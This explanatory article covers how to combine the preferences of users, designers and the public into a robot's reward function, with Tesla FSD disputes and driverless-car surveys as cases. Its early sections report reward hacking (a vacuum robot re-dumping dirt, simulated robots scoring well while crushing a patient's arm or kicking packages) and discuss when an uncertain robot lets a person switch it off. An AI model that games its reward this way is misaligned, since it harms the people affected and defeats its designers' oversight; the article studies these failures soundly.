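# Combining user, designer and public preferences in one robot reward function

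## One reward function and three parties

A reward function assigns a number to each state and action of a robot. The robot plans or learns to maximize the total of these numbers, so the function determines what the robot tries to do. Most robots affect several parties. A delivery robot brings dinner to a customer, belongs to a company that pays for its repairs, and shares the pavement with passers-by. Combining these parties' preferences means finding a single reward function that takes account of all of them. Robotics and machine learning provide the technical methods, but most of the proven results on how a group with conflicting wishes can reach one decision come from the older fields of voting theory and welfare economics.

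### States, actions and the sum of rewards

A robot's state is the set of facts about its situation that bear on what to do next. For the delivery robot, these include its position, its battery charge, the time since the order came in and the people nearby. The robot then takes an action, such as speeding up or turning into the cycle lane. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a cycle in which the robot observes the state, acts, and then observes the next state and a single number, the reward. A policy is the rule that determines what the robot does in each state. The robot learns by changing its policy to increase the total reward.

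A delivery that runs through states $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_T$ with actions $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_T$ earns the total

$$G = R(s_1,a_1) + R(s_2,a_2) + \dots + R(s_T,a_T),$$

where $R$ is the reward function. Traffic and pedestrians vary, so the same policy $\pi$ earns different totals on different days, and the robot looks for the policy with the highest expected total, $J(\pi) = E[G]$. The sum matters more than any one term in it. Waiting at a kerb costs the delivery robot a little reward now and may save a great deal ten seconds later, so a good policy waits.

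The robot needs one number because it has to rank policies. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) explains that the policy with the higher $J$ counts as the better one, and that even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the $J$ it optimises. Separate scores for speed and safety can't rank a faster policy against a safer one until somebody decides how much speed a unit of safety is worth. Control engineers negate $G$ and call it cost, while utility theorists call $G$ utility. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise treats maximising the expected sum of rewards as one case of maximising expected utility.

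### Why hand-written rewards miss

Somebody has to write $R$, and people are bad at it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) borrows a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. The robot maximizes its reward by endlessly dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again.

More realistic rewards fail too. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a car earns 1 point per metre of progress and loses 100 points for a collision. A one-kilometre trip that ends in a crash halfway earns 500 − 100 = 400 points, while staying parked earns 0, so a car maximising this reward would set out even if it were certain to crash halfway. Knox and colleagues compared these two outcomes under nine published reward functions for self-driving cars, and seven gave the crash the higher total.

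Raising the penalty to 1,000 fixes that comparison, since the crash now earns −500. But a completed trip earns 1,000, so a policy that completes one trip in three and crashes on the other two, which is one collision per kilometre, scores the same as staying parked. On this second test, none of the nine published functions required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17, although one of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards hardly apply.

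These teams were competent, but all eight that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained car behaved acceptably. That gives little evidence of how the same reward will work elsewhere. Omissions from the reward also do damage. If the reward counts progress but not the passenger's comfort, the car can accelerate and brake hard without penalty.

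Language models now write many reward functions, and these often score higher than human ones, but a robot with a high score can still behave in ways its designers did not intend. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared systems that write rewards this way in simulation, and two of the researchers rated recordings of the results. One simulated care robot, meant to scratch a patient's itch, scored well on the benchmark's reward although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. In the walking task, the benchmark's own reward was flawed. Scripts that made a humanoid hop while facing backwards, or rock in place, scored about as well as the best learned policies. *RDA* (2026) reports a case closer to the delivery robot. Under both human-written and machine-written rewards, a humanoid got its package to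 the goal by kicking or throwing it.

The two raters in the first of these studies agreed closely on whether a robot had done its task (a correlation of 0.83) but much less on whether it had done so in the way they expected (0.54). Two raters are weak evidence, but they were colleagues with no personal stake in the clips. A customer, a manufacturer and a pedestrian have less in common, so they would probably disagree more.

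### Users, designers and society

A reward function could express the intentions of users, designers or society. This division into three parties comes from descriptions of the work of Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist who studies value alignment, the problem of getting a machine to pursue the goals people actually have. The Computer History Museum's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, a short biography from his doctoral years at Berkeley, says that he wants algorithms to pursue "the intended goal of their users, designers, and society in general". Interviewers introduced him in nearly the same words in the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018) and on the podcast AXRP in 2021.

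The end user is the person the robot is serving, such as a passenger, patient or customer. The designer is the company or the engineers who write or train the reward function and are responsible for the product. Society is everyone else the robot affects and the public bodies that represent them.

Dividing the stakeholders into three parties is a simplification. For a self-driving car, Knox and colleagues list passengers, taxi and ride-sharing firms, manufacturers, regulators, research funders, cyclists and nearby residents, among others. They expect the right weights to differ between vehicles and between regions. Regulators and cyclists both count as society here, though they may well disagree.

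Whether designers should count as a separate party is also debatable. The designer writes the reward, so its wishes affect the result even if nobody intends them to, and it has its own interests in repair bills, liability and sales. One could argue that a designer is only there to carry out what the others want, and the current home page of Hadfield-Menell, now at MIT, mentions the goals and values of users and "of society as a whole" but not those of designers. In the 2018 interview, however, he described a trade-off between how much control the designer keeps over a system and how far the system responds to its user.

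Leaving a party out of the reward function has the same effect as leaving out a feature such as comfort. In the abstract of a talk at the University of Toronto, Hadfield-Menell describes a theoretical model with conditions under which unchecked optimisation of an incomplete goal eventually does worse than no optimisation at all. He then extends the model from missing features to missing people. Under the same conditions, a machine that serves one person's or one firm's values can be expected to harm whoever those values exclude. A delivery robot with a top speed and a small battery is far from unchecked optimisation, so the theorem shows the direction of the risk more than it predicts what will happen on pavements.

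### A robot that is unsure of its reward

If people cannot write down what they want, one remedy is for the robot not to treat the written version as final. In *Anca Dragan Interview* (2017), Anca Dragan, one of Hadfield-Menell's doctoral advisers, explained the Berkeley group's view to Ariel Conn. The group thinks a robot should be uncertain about its objective and should treat what people do and say as evidence about it. Dragan said AI researchers had always assumed that someone would know exactly which utility to specify, but that even experts find this very hard.

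The assistance game formalizes this view as a game in which a robot helps a person whose reward it does not know. In the version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined in 2016, the reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ depends on the state, the person's action, the robot's action and a parameter $\theta$ that stands for what the person wants. The person knows $\theta$, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. At every step both players act, each sees what the other did, and both receive the same reward. A robot that watches someone fetch coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for that person rather than get coffee for itself.

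Because the reward is shared, the person has a reason to teach the robot. In the 2016 paper's example, a person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. If the person does this, a robot that started with every $\theta$ equally likely and assumes the person chose as if working alone concludes only that the person prefers paperclips by some unknown margin. It makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers a near tie and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore lowers the value of the person's own items by 0.04 but raises the value of the robot's by 3.2.

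In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) study a block-building task with two possible target shapes. If the robot takes the person's moves at face value, as those of someone working alone, and starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, it can finish that shape whatever the person does. A robot that reads the same moves as deliberate hints builds the right one. They prove that for one class of games, the robot can compute this better behaviour in a single round of reasoning. In general, exact solutions still take too much computation, because the robot has to plan over everything it might come to believe.

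Approximate solutions can now handle much larger problems, though. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. The assistant cut a simulated builder's actions from about 245 to 179 and placed roughly a quarter of the house itself. Human participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper.

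Uncertainty also has a safety benefit. In the 2018 interview, Hadfield-Menell explained that a robot that is unsure of its objective and believes the person is perfectly rational will always let that person switch it off. But this guarantee fails if the model includes a small amount of human irrationality.

All these games have only one person in them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the preference change from round to round but keeps one human and one assistant. Hadfield-Menell called his own models "one robot one human", and the 2016 paper left groups with competing objectives to later work, which has to account for people who misreport what they want. Evidence makes the delivery robot less uncertain about what the customer wants, but even if it knew exactly what the customer and the residents wanted, it would still have to choose what to do when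 they disagreed.

### Four ways to deliver a dinner

A party's utility is a number that measures how much that party values an outcome. A welfare function combines the parties' utilities into one number, $W(u_{\text{user}}, u_{\text{designer}}, u_{\text{society}})$, which the robot can use as its reward.

Suppose the delivery robot can reach the customer in four ways. The utilities below are invented, and those in society's column represent an imagined survey of residents.

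| Option | End user | Designer | Society |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A: fast on the pavement | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| B: the cycle lane | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| C: slow on the pavement | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| D: a detour through quiet streets | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each column of the table runs from 0 for that party's worst option to 10 for its best. The customer wants hot food and likes speed. The designer gives the cycle lane 0 because traffic may wreck the robot, and likes the slow pavement run best. Residents most dislike a fast robot among pedestrians and would rather have it in the cycle lane. A point of the customer's utility may not be worth the same as a point of the residents', so any formula that adds the columns has to assume an exchange rate between them.

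A reward function copied from the customer's column sends the robot along A, the residents' worst option. Copying the designer's column gives C, the customer's worst, and copying the residents' column gives B, the designer's worst. The detour, D, ranks third for all three parties. Whether D is a fair compromise depends on the welfare function, which the table does not include.

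## Where the three parties want different things

The numbers in the delivery-robot table are invented, but drivers, car makers and regulators have had similar disagreements in real life. These are well documented, partly because a manufacturer that recalls a car in the United States has to file a report on the defect and its history. The records show what each party wanted the car to do and who got their way, though they don't describe a reward function.

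Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), has produced several such disputes. It steers, brakes and picks a speed, but the driver has to watch the road and stays responsible for what the car does. The driver is the end user, Tesla is the designer, and society includes nearby pedestrians, cyclists and other motorists, as well as regulators.

### Users against society: the rolling stop

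At an all-way stop, every road into the junction has a stop sign, and most US states require drivers to come to a complete halt. On 20 October 2020 Tesla sent a small group of early users a version of FSD that could creep through instead. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for this "rolling stop". The car would pass the sign at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) only if:

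1. the driver's FSD profile settings enabled the function;
2. the car was approaching an all-way stop;
3. it was travelling below 5.6 mph;
4. it detected no relevant moving cars near the junction;
5. it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there;
6. it had sufficient visibility on the approach;
7. every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car stopped completely. The driver controlled the first condition, and Tesla wrote the other six.

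The recall report does not name the profiles that met the first condition, and journalists gave different answers. Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs*, a Reuters story, mentions only "Assertive", while Stumpf (2022), in *Tesla Recalls 54,000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs*, names both "Average" and "Assertive". The text that Tesla displayed in the car is better evidence. As InsideEVs quoted it, the descriptions of "Average" and "Assertive" warned that the car might perform rolling stops, but the description of "Chill" did not. A driver could therefore get rolling stops by choosing "Average", the middle setting, which does not seem like a request to break traffic law.

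The profiles were also newer than the function. CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Beta* (2021) describes them as new in October 2021, and for about a year before that drivers apparently had none to choose from. Not Tesla App's *FSD v10.3 Release Notes* lists rolling stops first among the behaviours that the profiles let drivers control.

Officials at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, met Tesla on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the function. On 20 January Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars, and it planned to switch the function off with a software update in early February. The company knew of no crashes or injuries. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "there were no safety issues", because the car slowed to about 2 mph and went on only if the view was clear. NHTSA pointed out that the federal ban on selling unreasonably risky vehicles covers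 deliberate design choices. In its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, Tesla called the function a safety defect, but it probably used that wording because recall law expects it, so the letter is weak evidence that anyone at Tesla had changed their mind.

The delivery robot's choice between A, the fast run on the pavement, and B, the cycle lane, divides the parties in the same way. The customer and the company both prefer A, and only the residents object. In Tesla's case the objectors prevailed. Tesla removed the rolling stop from every car, including those of drivers who had chosen it, much as a law rules out an option before anyone weighs it against the others.

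A similar dispute over speed in Europe has so far led to something closer to a compromise. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, in the Dutch-market edition of the owner's manual, describes a speed offset that drivers can set to let the car exceed the limit by a chosen percentage. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, objected. Its *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), published in September, asked the European Commission and member states to reject two of the system's speed functions. Tesla then asked the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, to approve a tighter cap. RDW agreed in November, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). On a street with a limit of 50 km/h, the change lowers the maximum speed from 75 km/h to 55 km/h. EU member states may vote on 15 December on approving the system, now called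 Tesla Assisted Driving (ETSC, *Q&A*, 2026).

### Users against designers: who picks the speed

American drivers used to have a similar control. An earlier US edition of the manual, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, describes a "Max Speed Offset", a percentage above the detected limit that the car could use when it had to go faster to keep up with traffic. Version 14 of FSD, released in October 2025, replaced the offset with named speed profiles. The current edition, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, lists five of them:

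| Profile | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Sloth | drives under the speed limit |
| Chill | keeps to slower lanes and rarely changes lane |
| Standard | drives at normal speed and matches the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | drives faster and changes lane more often |
| Mad Max | drives faster than in Hurry, with still more lane changes |

The car also uses posted limits, navigation data, the speed of nearby vehicles and past data from other Teslas. The driver picks a name, and Tesla decides what speed it means on a given road.

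In *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' got me a speeding ticket* (2026), Fred Lambert, editor of the electric vehicle news site Electrek, describes using the system in Quebec on its "Standard" setting. Less than two minutes after he switched it on, a police officer stopped him for driving at 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. With the old control, Lambert would have set an offset of 15 km/h, which he reckons would have kept the car at about 65. The law allowed 50, the driver wanted 65 and the designer's software drove at 78. Lambert accepts that he is responsible for the ticket, but he objects that Tesla holds him accountable for the speed after taking away his means of setting it.

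This is one driver's story, and his dashcam footage does not show which profile was active. But Tesla removed the control on purpose. Larry's World's *Tesla's FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed* quotes Phil Duan, a Tesla principal software engineer, who called a set speed a leftover from cruise control and wrote that "almost all user inputs are considered errors." *Tesla Just Confirmed Max Speed Control Is Not Coming Back to FSD*, a blog post by the parts seller EVANNEX, quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, who called maximum-speed control "an anti pattern" and said the company is working on learning users' implied preferences instead.

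Tesla's view has some merit. The same 15 km/h offset may be too cautious on an empty motorway and dangerous in heavy rain, so software that learned how a driver adjusts to conditions could serve that driver better. But the software could learn preferences and still follow explicit instructions, and a number the driver enters is unusually clear evidence of what the driver wants. Lambert's preference also depended on local policing and his own tolerance for risk, which the car would struggle to infer from a few taps on the accelerator.

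Designers influence users' choices through defaults too. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) reports that an update in late 2025 changed the default profile for new cars and first-time users from Standard to Sloth. By then both Chill and Standard could exceed the posted limit. A new owner who never changes the setting now gets a car that stays below the limit, which is probably closer to what pedestrians want than to what many drivers would choose.

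### Designers against society: slow streets and school zones

A Belgian road test came closer to isolating the designer's part, because the driver had asked for no extra speed. Johanna.be, a group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, drove a Tesla Model 3 for about 400 km over three days in July 2026. Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026) reports that the car was set to the Standard profile, with a speed offset of zero and the contextual maximum-speed function switched off. The car still exceeded the limit on 16 of 29 30-km/h stretches of road in Brussels, and in 5 of 12 residential "home zones", where the limit is 20 km/h. It also repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on streets where Belgian law forbids it, and the driver had to stop several attempts.

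Accounts of the test differ over how fast the car went. The group johanna.be gives an average of 44 km/h on the stretches where the car was speeding, in *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026). Carscoops explains that this figure averages the highest speed on each stretch, so the usual speed was lower. The group's most alarming comparison, credited to the World Health Organization, is that a pedestrian hit at 44 km/h is nearly six times as likely to die as one hit at 30 km/h, but the car did not hold 44 km/h all the way along these streets.

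On roughly 90% of the 30 km/h stretches, the car's screen showed the driver a limit that was too high, so the car's speeding in residential streets doesn't show that Tesla prefers it. Sometimes the car detected the 30 km/h sign and then went back to displaying 50. If the software has the wrong limit, even a reward function with a huge penalty for speeding will let the car speed. The car also generally drove carefully and courteously around pedestrians and cyclists, which doesn't suggest that Tesla is indifferent to them. The test covered one car and one software version on selected roads, so it doesn't show how common these failures are.

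Johanna.be and Tesla also disagree about the standard, because Johanna.be compares the car's speed with the posted limit and Tesla compares it with the speed of other drivers. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), another Reuters story, reports that Tesla published its own study earlier in September. According to the company, cars with FSD do not speed excessively and drive at the same speed as the traffic around them. The other drivers are part of society too, and some of them would be annoyed to follow a car that kept to 30.

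Public bodies were also divided. RDW had approved the system in April 2026, and the Flemish transport ministry later authorised it in Belgium, but Sweden and other countries raised concerns about speeding. Johanna.be asked RDW and the ministry to reconsider. RDW replied that it would assess the report in context. A ministry spokesperson called FSD "a learning system" and said the driver "remains 100% responsible". In the Belgian test, however, the driver had set the offset to zero and then had to supervise a car that displayed the wrong limit. Under the ministry's position, the driver pays the fine, but the software still controls the speed unless the driver notices the mistake and intervenes.

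Driverless taxis remove even that check. On 23 September 2026 NHTSA received a petition claiming that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. On 9 October the agency opened a file on the petition, a step that comes before any full investigation. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at about 1,000 and lists four reports and no crashes. Three of the reports are social-media posts that came with the petition. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026), a Bloomberg story of 13 October, notes that the agency had not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

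Some of these taxis are Cybercabs, which Tesla put into commercial service in Austin, Texas, in September. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that they have no conventional brake pedal, accelerator or steering wheel. A passenger therefore can't slow the car in the usual way, and Tesla's software sets the speed. If the petition is right, the dispute is between Tesla, as the designer, and society, rather than with the end user.

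Here too the cause may be a mistake. The University of Queensland (2026) account of 100 days with FSD reports that the system had trouble with school zones and other limits that apply only at certain times. NHTSA and a second federal agency have investigated Waymo, the leading robotaxi operator, because its cars failed to slow or stop properly for school buses. A pedestrian can't tell whether a car misread a sign or its designer gave the sign little weight. Better perception would fix a misreading, but correcting a low weight would require a different reward.

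### Who should the car protect?

Researchers have also asked people directly what they want, usually in more dramatic cases than driving a few kilometres per hour faster. In 2014 the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, polled readers of a robotics website about the "tunnel problem", a dilemma Jason Millar had described there. You are alone in a self-driving car on a mountain road. A child trips and falls in front of a tunnel entrance, and the car can drive on and kill the child or swerve into the wall and kill you.

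In Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014), 64% of respondents would have the car drive on and 36% would have it swerve. Nearly half found the question easy, and their answers split about the same way as everyone else's. When asked who should decide how the car responds, 44% chose the passenger, 33% lawmakers and 12% the manufacturer or designer.

A follow-up article, Robohub's *My (autonomous) car, my safety* (2014), reports people's reasons. Among those who would drive on, 32% blamed the child for being in the road, and 20% thought a car should always put its passenger first. Another 13% argued that if cars sacrificed their passengers, fewer people would buy them and more people would die in ordinary crashes. Among those who would not drive on, 36% gave altruistic reasons, 14% said the child had more years to live, and 11% said that passengers accept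 a risk when they get into the car.

People who wanted the passenger to decide mostly cited personal freedom (55%). Those who wanted lawmakers to decide cited impartiality (30%), democratic legitimacy (27%) and the need for a uniform rule (27%). Those who preferred designers mainly cited the designers' expertise (63%).

These percentages come from only 113 people, 93 men and 20 women, who read a robotics site and chose to answer. The 12% who favoured designers were about 14 respondents, and the 63% of them who cited expertise were perhaps nine. Even with a random sample of this size, chance alone could move the 64% by about nine percentage points either way, and that margin doesn't account for bias from who chose to take part. The poll is more useful for the reasons respondents gave than as a measure of opinion.

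Larger surveys found that people's answers also depend on whether they are judging the car or considering buying it. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) ran six online studies between June and November 2015, each with 182 to 451 US participants. They recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and excluded anyone who failed an attention check.

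In the first study, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale of how cars ought to be programmed, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), their median answer was 85. But in the second study, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save just one pedestrian. That fits the tunnel poll, where one life was also at stake on each side and most respondents would not have the car swerve.

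In the third study, participants imagined riding with a co-worker, with a family member or alone, and said how likely they were to buy each kind of car on a scale from 1 to 100. Even with a family member on board, they rated sacrificing the passengers above the midpoint for morality. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would do this was 19, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers even if that meant killing 10 or 20 pedestrians.

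In the fourth study, participants divided 100 points among several algorithms on each of three criteria. The algorithm that would kill its own passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars, and 33 for use in a car participants would buy themselves.

People in these studies wanted other people's cars to minimise casualties and their own car to protect them. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone is better off if all cars minimise casualties, yet each buyer is tempted to choose one that does not. It also complicates the division into three parties, because the same person would fill in one column as a passenger and another as a pedestrian, whereas the customer and the residents in the delivery-robot table are different people. A designer who surveys "the public" will therefore get different utilities depending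 on which role the questions bring to mind.

Participants did not want regulation, the usual remedy for a social dilemma. In the fifth study, average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice was below the midpoint in every scenario, although it was higher for algorithms than for human drivers. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying was 59 without such a law and 21 with one.

Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a law of this kind could cost lives by delaying the adoption of safer cars. A little algebra shows how easily that could happen. Suppose that each self-driving car that protects its passengers saves an average of $L$ lives a year compared with the human-driven car it replaces, and that a casualty-minimising car saves $m$ more. If $p$ people buy a car without the law and $q$ buy one with it, the law saves lives only when

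$$q(L+m) > pL, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{m}{L} > \frac{p}{q} - 1.$$

If sales fell in proportion to the survey answers, $p/q$ would be 59/21, or about 2.8, and the sacrifice rule would have to save 1.8 times as many lives as all the car's other safety advantages combined. Stated intentions are a poor guide to sales, but a much smaller drop could still cancel the rule's benefit. Situations in which a car must kill someone are rare, so $m$ is probably small. If $m$ were a hundredth of $L$, a fall in sales of about 1% would be enough.

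The studies are limited because their participants were Mechanical Turk workers, who are not a representative sample of Americans, and were guessing about a product that none of them could buy, with no price attached. Every scenario also made the outcome certain, whereas the outcomes of a real car's choices are uncertain. Bonnefon and colleagues saw the reluctance to buy as public feeling about a very new issue and thought it might not last. Since 2015, robotaxis have also made it possible to ride in a driverless car without buying one, and someone choosing a taxi for a ten-minute trip may not ask whom it would protect in a crash.

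The recorded disputes also differ in structure from the survey questions. When Tesla set the conditions for a rolling stop, it was weighing a few seconds saved for the driver against a small extra risk to other people at a very large number of junctions, not choosing between a passenger and ten pedestrians. Designers make this sort of trade-off far more often than they face anything like the tunnel problem, and a survey about certain death gives them little help in deciding how much risk to accept.

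## How each party's wishes become a reward

Everyday choices are evidence of how people weigh a little time against a little risk. A customer picks a fast route over a detour, an engineer writes a penalty for hitting kerbs, and residents tell a surveyor which of two robots they would rather meet on the pavement. The robot cannot observe the reward behind any of these acts, so it has to infer it. The methods for all three parties assume that people usually choose what they value more but sometimes make mistakes.

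### Learning from the end user

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, express this assumption as a formula. Suppose a person picks option $c$ from a set $C$, and let $R(c)$ be the total reward of the robot run that the option stands for. The probability of that choice is

$$P(c \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta R(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta R(c')}}.$$

An option's chance grows exponentially with its reward. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and at a very high $\beta$ the person almost always picks the best. Jeon and colleagues call behaviour that fits the formula a reward-rational choice. The robot reverses it with Bayes' rule,

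$$P(R \mid c) \propto P(c \mid R)\,P(R),$$

where $P(R)$ is the probability it gave to the reward function $R$ before it saw the choice.

Suppose the delivery robot has a new customer who either is in a hurry or has ordered soup and mainly wants it not to spill. The hurried customer has the end user's utilities from the delivery-robot table. The soup customer's utilities are also invented.

| | A: fast on the pavement | B: the cycle lane | C: slow on the pavement | D: the detour |
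|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| In a hurry | 10 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Ordered soup | 0 | 3 | 10 | 6 |

The robot initially assigns each a probability of 50% and assumes $\beta$ is 0.2. The app offers A and D, and the customer picks A. A customer in a hurry would pick A with probability $e^{2}/(e^{2}+e^{1})$, or 0.73, and a soup customer with probability $e^{0}/(e^{0}+e^{1.2})$, or 0.23. The robot's belief that the customer is in a hurry therefore rises from 50% to 0.73/(0.73 + 0.23), or 76%. If the customer makes the same choice again, it rises to 91%.

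The options a person turned down matter as much as the one they took. If the app had offered all four runs and the customer had still picked A, the belief would have gone from 50% to 86% in one step, because a soup customer with C on offer would hardly ever pick A. A robot that assumes the customer considered all four, when the app showed only two, will be too confident. Jeon and colleagues warn about this risk, since for most behaviour the robot has to guess what the options were:

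| What the person does | Options the person had | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two runs | the two runs | the run itself |
| Demonstrates a run | every run the person could have shown | the run itself |
| Pushes the robot's arm | every possible push | the old path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | switching off or doing nothing | stopping there or carrying on |

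A push is a correction that moves the robot's arm at only one moment, so the robot first works out how the whole path would change to fit the push. It then treats that path as better than the ones other pushes would have produced. Tesla would presumably treat a press of the accelerator similarly in its plan to learn drivers' implied preferences. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were most useful at the start, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were more useful later for fine-tuning.

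Doubling every reward in the formula and halving $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so we cannot tell from choices alone whether one customer cares twice as much as another or just chooses twice as carefully. This makes it hard to compare a customer's points with a resident's. The formula also assumes that every answer reflects a preference, so the robot fits its reward to noise when an answer doesn't. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that answers to comparison questions range from stable preferences, through weak ones that people form on the spot, to responses with no preference behind them.

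### Reading the designer's reward as evidence

Designers state their wishes explicitly by writing a reward function. But hand-written rewards often fail to capture what the designer wants, especially in situations the designer never thought about. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a robot treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. In other situations, the written reward may provide very little evidence of what the designer wants.

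In one example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with only dirt and grass and writes a reward that works well there. Her reward has no penalty for lava, so if the robot later encounters lava and follows the reward literally, it drives straight in.

Let $w^*$ be the weights the designer really wants on each feature, such as steps on grass, and let $\tilde w$ be the weights she wrote down. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average count of each feature when a robot follows the written reward on the test maps. A designer who tests her work is more likely to write rewards that lead to good behaviour there:

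$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\!\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right).$$

This is the formula for a customer's choice again, with all the rewards she could have written as the options. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp\!\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right)}{Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*),$$

where $Z(w^*)$ adds up the same exponential over every reward she could have written. On maps without lava, the lava count is zero whatever she writes. The lava weight therefore multiplies zero and has no effect on the fraction, and the robot ends up knowing exactly as much about lava as it did before it read her reward. It can be fairly sure about grass and dirt and still have no idea about lava.

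Being uncertain about the designer's true reward helps only if the robot also plans cautiously. Suppose the delivery robot's designer tested it only in summer. In January it can save 3 points of time by crossing an icy stretch, and it assigns equal probability to the designer's true reward for crossing ice being −20, 0 or +20. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward values crossing at +3 and crosses. A robot that plans for the worst case values crossing at −17 and goes round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used worst-case planning in their tests for this reason.

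They compared the two kinds of robot on small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. In the harder tests, the robot had no label for lava, only 50 sensor readings for each square. When the designer's reward was a direct function of those readings, the cautious robot still mostly avoided the lava, but the literal one did not. Both did worse when the designer first used a program to classify squares as dirt, grass or target from the readings, because the program sometimes mistook lava for a target. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed during training disagreed, and the cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors detected.

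Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot this cautious avoids a giant pot of gold as readily as it avoids lava, if nobody mentioned gold. Calculating $Z$ also takes a lot of computation, since the robot has to work out how it would behave under each reward the designer could have written. They got round this by having the robot act as if the designer had demonstrated the behaviour a number of times. The more it trusts the designer, the more demonstrations it assumes. Their simple model of the designer's mistakes doesn't account for a company that makes the same mistake every time, such as underrating how much a fast robot frightens people.

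Even with perfect inference, the robot learns only what the designer wanted. If the company never cared whether its robots woke the residents, the robot will correctly learn that waking them doesn't matter to the company.

### Learning what a society values

A robot can't learn society's preferences by watching one person. One option is to train a single reward model on comparisons from many people, but this hides any differences between them. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, instead look for a small number of groups whose members want similar things.

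The method assumes that people agree on what each value means but differ in how much it matters to them. Every option gets a score for each value. A group's reward for an option is the sum of these scores, each multiplied by the weight the group gives that value, and the weights add up to 1. The program needs two sets of comparisons: which of two options does better on a given value, and which of the two each person would choose.

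They tested this on an older Swiss survey in which 388 train travellers each made nine choices between two routes, for a total of 3,492 choices. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers chose time, cost and comfort as the three values. They also supplied the first set of comparisons themselves, ranking the faster route higher on time and the cheaper one higher on cost. A route ranked higher on comfort if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. If one route had fewer changes but the other had a shorter interval, the program could give either one the higher comfort score.

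To form the groups, the program gives each one random starting weights. It puts every traveller in the group whose weights best predict that traveller's choices, using the two-option version of the formula above. Then it adjusts each group's weights to fit its members, and repeats both steps. Occasionally it adds or removes a group at random to avoid settling too early on a poor grouping. It favours groupings that predict individual choices well and whose groups clearly differ.

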